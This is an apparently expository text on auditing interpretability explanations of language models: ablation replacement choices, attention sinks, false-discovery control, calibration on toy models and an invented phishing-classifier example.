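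An auditor can also plant something irrelevant in a normal input. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) covered the top left corner of every training image with a random patch of 10 by 10 pixels. Test accuracy hardly changed, yet the gradient maps were non-zero on the patch. Non-zero values alone are weak evidence of a bad map because they could be tiny, so the auditor should compare them with the values on patches of the same size elsewhere.

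Randomising the model, by contrast, tests whether the explanation depends on what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data, much like the output of an edge detector. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's internal vectors. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those obtained with 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

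### Removing a choice

Before interpreting an ablation, the auditor has to confirm that it removed the intended component. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that wrongly zeroed a slice of the attention block's output, where the output matrix has already mixed all the heads. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, this code's estimates of the heads' effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from zeroing the same heads before the mixing, and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

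An intervention can also fail to happen. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) describes an early run in which the ablation code had silently detached from the model, and the results looked just like a real null result. Alam then required every ablation to change the next-token probabilities by a minimum amount and to alter the generated text.

The auditor next chooses what replaces the removed output. Suppose a component adds an amount with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to the gap between two answers' scores. The expected squared change in the gap is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ if the replacement is zero, $\sigma^2$ if it is the component's average output, and $2\sigma^2$ if it is the component's output on another, randomly drawn input (a *resampled* ablation).

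| Component | Zero | Average | Resampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always adds 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Adds 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second component carries information about the input, yet zeroing it does five times as much damage as resampling it. An auditor who only compared the damage from each would call it structural. It is safer to call a choice structural only if removal has an effect and resampling has none.

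Replacing a head's output with zeros needs no extra data, but the model may never have received a zero there in training. Replacing it with its average takes one pass over a set of reference texts, and the average can also be a value the head never writes. For example, a head that writes +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest has an average of 0. Resampling inserts an output the head produced on another text. That output may not fit the current text, and the result depends on which text it came from, so each item needs several runs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists a further option, which is to use whichever constant does the least damage. If even that constant does harm, the model needs something that varies with the input.

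The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for mathematical word problems. Performance fell by 40.6 percent when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36.3 percent when averages did, compared with about 6 percent when five random heads were removed. Most of what these heads contribute therefore varies with the input.

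With sinks, the result can depend on what replaces the original value. Sun and colleagues replaced massive activations with zeros and with their averages. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest of these activations varied by only about 1 percent of its average size across texts, so it can carry very little information about any particular text. Yet zeroing the massive activations crippled the model, while replacing them with their averages did not. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

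A model can need a sink for two reasons, even if the sink carries little content. Later layers learned to work with the constant that the sink supplies, so they receive unfamiliar inputs when it disappears. The sink also keeps attention weight away from other tokens. In the earlier example of a head with ten keys, zeroing the sink's vector lowers the limit on the output's length from 0.07 to 0.02. Blocking attention to the sink moves all the weight to the other nine tokens, so the output can reach a length of 1, and the damage comes from this new output rather than from losing information about the text.

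A ranking by ablation damage can therefore have many sinks near the top. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that many of its top heads were sinks, especially early in training, and filters them out before ranking the rest. Removing only heads in which every token attended most to the first token wasn't enough, because other heads were still becoming sinks. An auditor should list such heads as structural instead of dropping them, so readers can see how many there were.

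Removing one head can also change where later heads attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) controls for this by recording all attention weights in a normal run and reusing them in the ablated run. Its results were similar to those of ordinary ablation, but a large difference would mean that much of the ablation's effect comes from changes in where later heads attend.

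The log-probability of the correct answer can register damage that accuracy misses. GPT-2 small got 0 percent of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5 percent right on the copying task, so ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing an answer. Broken output also needs its own category, because it can look like improvement. In one of Alam's runs on Llama, ablation appeared to cut the rate of unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, but 31 percent of the answers were unclassifiable, so Alam excluded the run.

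### Keeping the choice and replacing the content

For an attention entry, the auditor keeps the attention weight and replaces the value vector with one from an equivalent token in another text. For an expert, the gate weight stays and the output comes from the same expert on another token. A filter or an autoencoder feature passes on a single number, so the donor text supplies that number. With $z$ the original score gap and $z_r$ the gap with donor $r$, the average effect over $R$ donors is

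$$D = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} |z - z_r|.$$

The auditor compares $D$ with the values obtained by making the same swaps between empty inputs. Donors should match the original's format but lack the content in question. If the donors also contain that content, an informative choice will look structural.

A positive result shows that the content matters but not which part of it. An auditor can easily name the wrong part, as Alam's study illustrates. It examined heads that an existing method identifies as sources of social bias, in a task where the model either picks one of two social groups or declines to. In Qwen-2.5-7B, scoring the heads by response length, without using the fairness labels, gave scores that had a correlation of −0.95 with the bias scores, so the heads seemed to be tracking length.

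Alam then changed the prompts so that length and fairness no longer went together. Among one-sentence answers, length explained 1 percent of the variation in the heads' scores, while the fairness label correlated strongly with the scores. But the label couldn't be singled out as the explanation, because in 59 of the 60 answers it coincided with whether the answer named a social group. Separating such explanations requires donor texts that differ from the original in one property at a time.

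Step 6 sorts each choice into one of the three kinds defined at the start, or marks it undecided if the result is too noisy to classify. A choice is accidental only if the selected item had a low score and the upper end of the confidence interval for its effect lies below a tolerance fixed in advance. An effect of 0.1 with an interval from −0.3 to 0.5 is undecided. An item with a high score and no effect is neither an accidental choice nor a reason for the output, and the report should say so.

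### How many findings are false

If an auditor tests 1,000 heads at the 5 percent level and none of them matters, about 50 will still pass by chance. If 100 do matter and the test detects 80 of them, about 45 of the other 900 will also pass by chance, so 36 percent of the 125 findings will be false.

Bonferroni's correction would require a p-value of at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, for each head. The formula for $p$ needs at least 19,999 comparisons to produce a value that low, so an auditor with 100 empty inputs would reject every head regardless of the data. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from low to high, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $kq/m$, and accepts the first $k$ items. On average, no more than a share $q$ of the accepted items are false, provided that the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable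 way.

Another method gives each candidate a knockoff, an artificial copy with the same statistical relationships to the other candidates but no link of its own to the outcome. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses this method to select 129 autoencoder features at a false discovery rate of 10 percent, which allows for about 13 false ones. The guarantee holds on average over repeated analyses, so a particular list can contain more false features.

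Reporting only the strongest result adds another forced maximum. As with filter scores, the highest of 1,000 pure-noise effects will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The auditor should pick heads on one set of texts and measure them on another, as Huang did. The five heads selected on the first half of the copying examples lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on the second half. Random sets of five lowered it by 0.029 on average, and layer-matched sets by 0.051. None of the 1,000 random sets lowered it as much as the selected heads did.

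Huang also tested whether the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The p-value was 0.078, and a larger run planned in advance gave 0.274. The heads therefore matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for other tasks.

One random set isn't enough for such a comparison. When Alam ablated random sets matched by layer, the rates of unfair answers ranged from 0.641 to 1.000, so a comparison with just one of those sets could have made almost any selected set look helpful or harmful.

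### Calibrating on a model with known answers

Before auditing a large model, the auditor can run all the steps on a small one where the right verdicts are known. Ran-Milo's trigger task is suitable because a trained softmax model makes all three kinds of choice. At positions without a trigger, the weight on the BOS token is structural and the traces of weight on ordinary tokens are accidental. At the trigger, the weights on ordinary tokens are informative. In Ran-Milo's ReLU construction, every weight is zero at positions without a trigger, so any reason the audit reports for those positions is false.

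Suppose the auditor generates 1,000 texts of 16 tokens each. Excluding BOS positions, the texts contain 1,000 triggers and 14,000 idle positions. The audit labels the head's choice informative at 1,350 positions, 950 of which are triggers. Its precision is $950/1{,}350 = 0.70$ and its recall is $950/1{,}000 = 0.95$. Plain accuracy would be a poor score here because labeling every position idle would be 93 percent accurate.

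Precision doesn't carry over to a model with a different share of informative choices. This audit wrongly accepts 400 of 14,000 idle positions, or 2.9 percent. If only one choice in 100 were informative, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.25. The auditor should therefore report both error rates along with the precision.

The trigger task also shows when a cutoff is too strict. With the trigger at position 16, the head averages 15 tokens, each with a weight of 0.067. An audit that ignores weights below 0.1 would discard all 15, although together they make up the whole output.

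Good results on this task are a minimum requirement. A full-size model has many more layers and more ways to compensate for an ablation, so error rates are likely to be higher there.

### Weak signals that matter together

Discarding every component that has no individual effect can leave out a real reason, because two components may each be sufficient on their own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either one doesn't change the output, because the other still copies $X$. An auditor who tests one component at a time would conclude that the output has no cause.

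Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output, which shows that $A$ can produce it. The auditor can do the same by putting an item's content into an empty input. If the output needed both components, inserting one would do nothing, but removing either would change the output, so an audit needs both insertion and removal tests. Chen and colleagues use a version of the insertion test on sets of heads in media-bias classifiers. They mask the words that experts had marked as biased, restore the heads' original outputs, and measure how much of the gap between biased and unbiased sentences returns.

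The auditor also needs to test the discarded items together, by removing them all at once and comparing the effect with that of removing equally large groups on empty inputs. If the output changes, the auditor can narrow down the cause by splitting the group in half and testing each half. If the whole group has an effect but neither half does, the halves probably contain substitutes for each other.

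Attributions of zero need the same caution. *Null importance* (2026) notes that gradient times input is zero wherever the gradient vanishes. This happens when an output is saturated, so a word that pushed a detector to its maximum can get an attribution of zero.

### An invented case with 40 items

In this invented example, a language model labels an email as phishing, and the explanation lists 40 items: 22 attention entries, 8 experts and 10 autoencoder features. The score gap between "phishing" and "safe" is 4.0.

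All 40 items come from forced selectors. Eleven have margins close to zero, which the auditor notes without removing them.

For step 3, the auditor collects 399 harmless emails of similar length and layout, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.0025. Fifteen items have a p-value below 0.05. Under Benjamini–Hochberg with $q = 0.10$, the limit for the $k$-th smallest p-value is $0.0025k$. The twelfth is 0.0275, below its limit of 0.030. The thirteenth is 0.0375, above its limit of 0.0325, and no later value passes. Twelve items therefore stand out from the harmless emails.

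The auditor still tests the other 28, since a structural choice can have the same score on every email. To set a limit for removal effects, the auditor makes the same 40 removals on each of 99 harmless emails and records the largest change for each email. The limit is 0.15, which only 5 percent of these maxima exceed. Setting it takes 3,960 runs, compared with 40 for the audited email. Thirteen items have removal effects above the limit, including seven of the 12 that stood out.

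Next, the auditor replaces the content of these 13 items with content from 20 donor emails. Five of them, all of which stood out in step 3, have an average effect above a limit that the auditor set in the same way from swaps between harmless emails. The other eight are structural, and most are attention entries on the BOS token.

That leaves 27 items with no individual effect. Removing all of them together lowers the gap by 0.80, well outside the range for groups of that size on harmless emails. Repeatedly splitting the group traces 0.70 of this drop to four attention entries on copies of the same suspicious link. Each copy could stand in for the others, so removing one entry alone had no effect. Replacing the content of all four together also changes the gap. Removing the remaining 23 items changes it by 0.08, which is within the normal range.

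| Verdict | Items |
| --- | --- |
| Informative individually | 5 |
| Informative as a group | 4 |
| Structural | 8 |
| No effect found | 23 |
| Total | 40 |

The explanation now has six entries: five single items and the repeated link. One of the 23 items without an effect had stood out in step 3, so the report lists it as a high-scoring item that the model didn't need here. The report also gives the limits, the donor emails and the counts for all four verdicts.

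### Judging an audit done by others

Audits often support their conclusions with a faithfulness score, which measures how much the output changes when someone deletes the highest-ranked parts of the input. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that common tests for image models often can't distinguish real relevance maps from random ones. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, the method that scores best depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Gradient times input is among the best methods when the replacement is zeros, and the plain gradient is among the best when it is uniform noise. A faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence unless the audit also reports the score for a random ranking and states what replaced the deleted parts.

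Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They want authors to state five choices behind an attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path between reference and input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit through the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting uncertainty, comparisons with null models, and any alternative explanations that the evidence does not rule out.

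A reader can check most of the following without rerunning anything:

- The audit gives the number of items tested, and its verdicts add up to that number.
- It includes results on matched empty inputs, and on some of them it reports no reason at all. An audit that always finds a reason is a forced selector itself.
- It shows that the interventions took effect, and that the same procedure can detect a known effect. Alam found no set of heads whose removal reduced unfair answers, but removing the heads that scored highest on the opposite label reliably destroyed the model's refusals. The failure to find bias heads is more credible for that reason.
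- It measures the selected items on data that played no part in selecting them, and compares them with many random sets.
- It names the replacement used in each ablation and reports structural choices separately.
- It limits any claim that a component is idle to the kinds of input tested. The head that Guo and colleagues found dormant on Wikipedia was needed for computer code.
- It reports predictions that failed. Alam made four before the experiment on response length, and the two about the fairness label turned out wrong.
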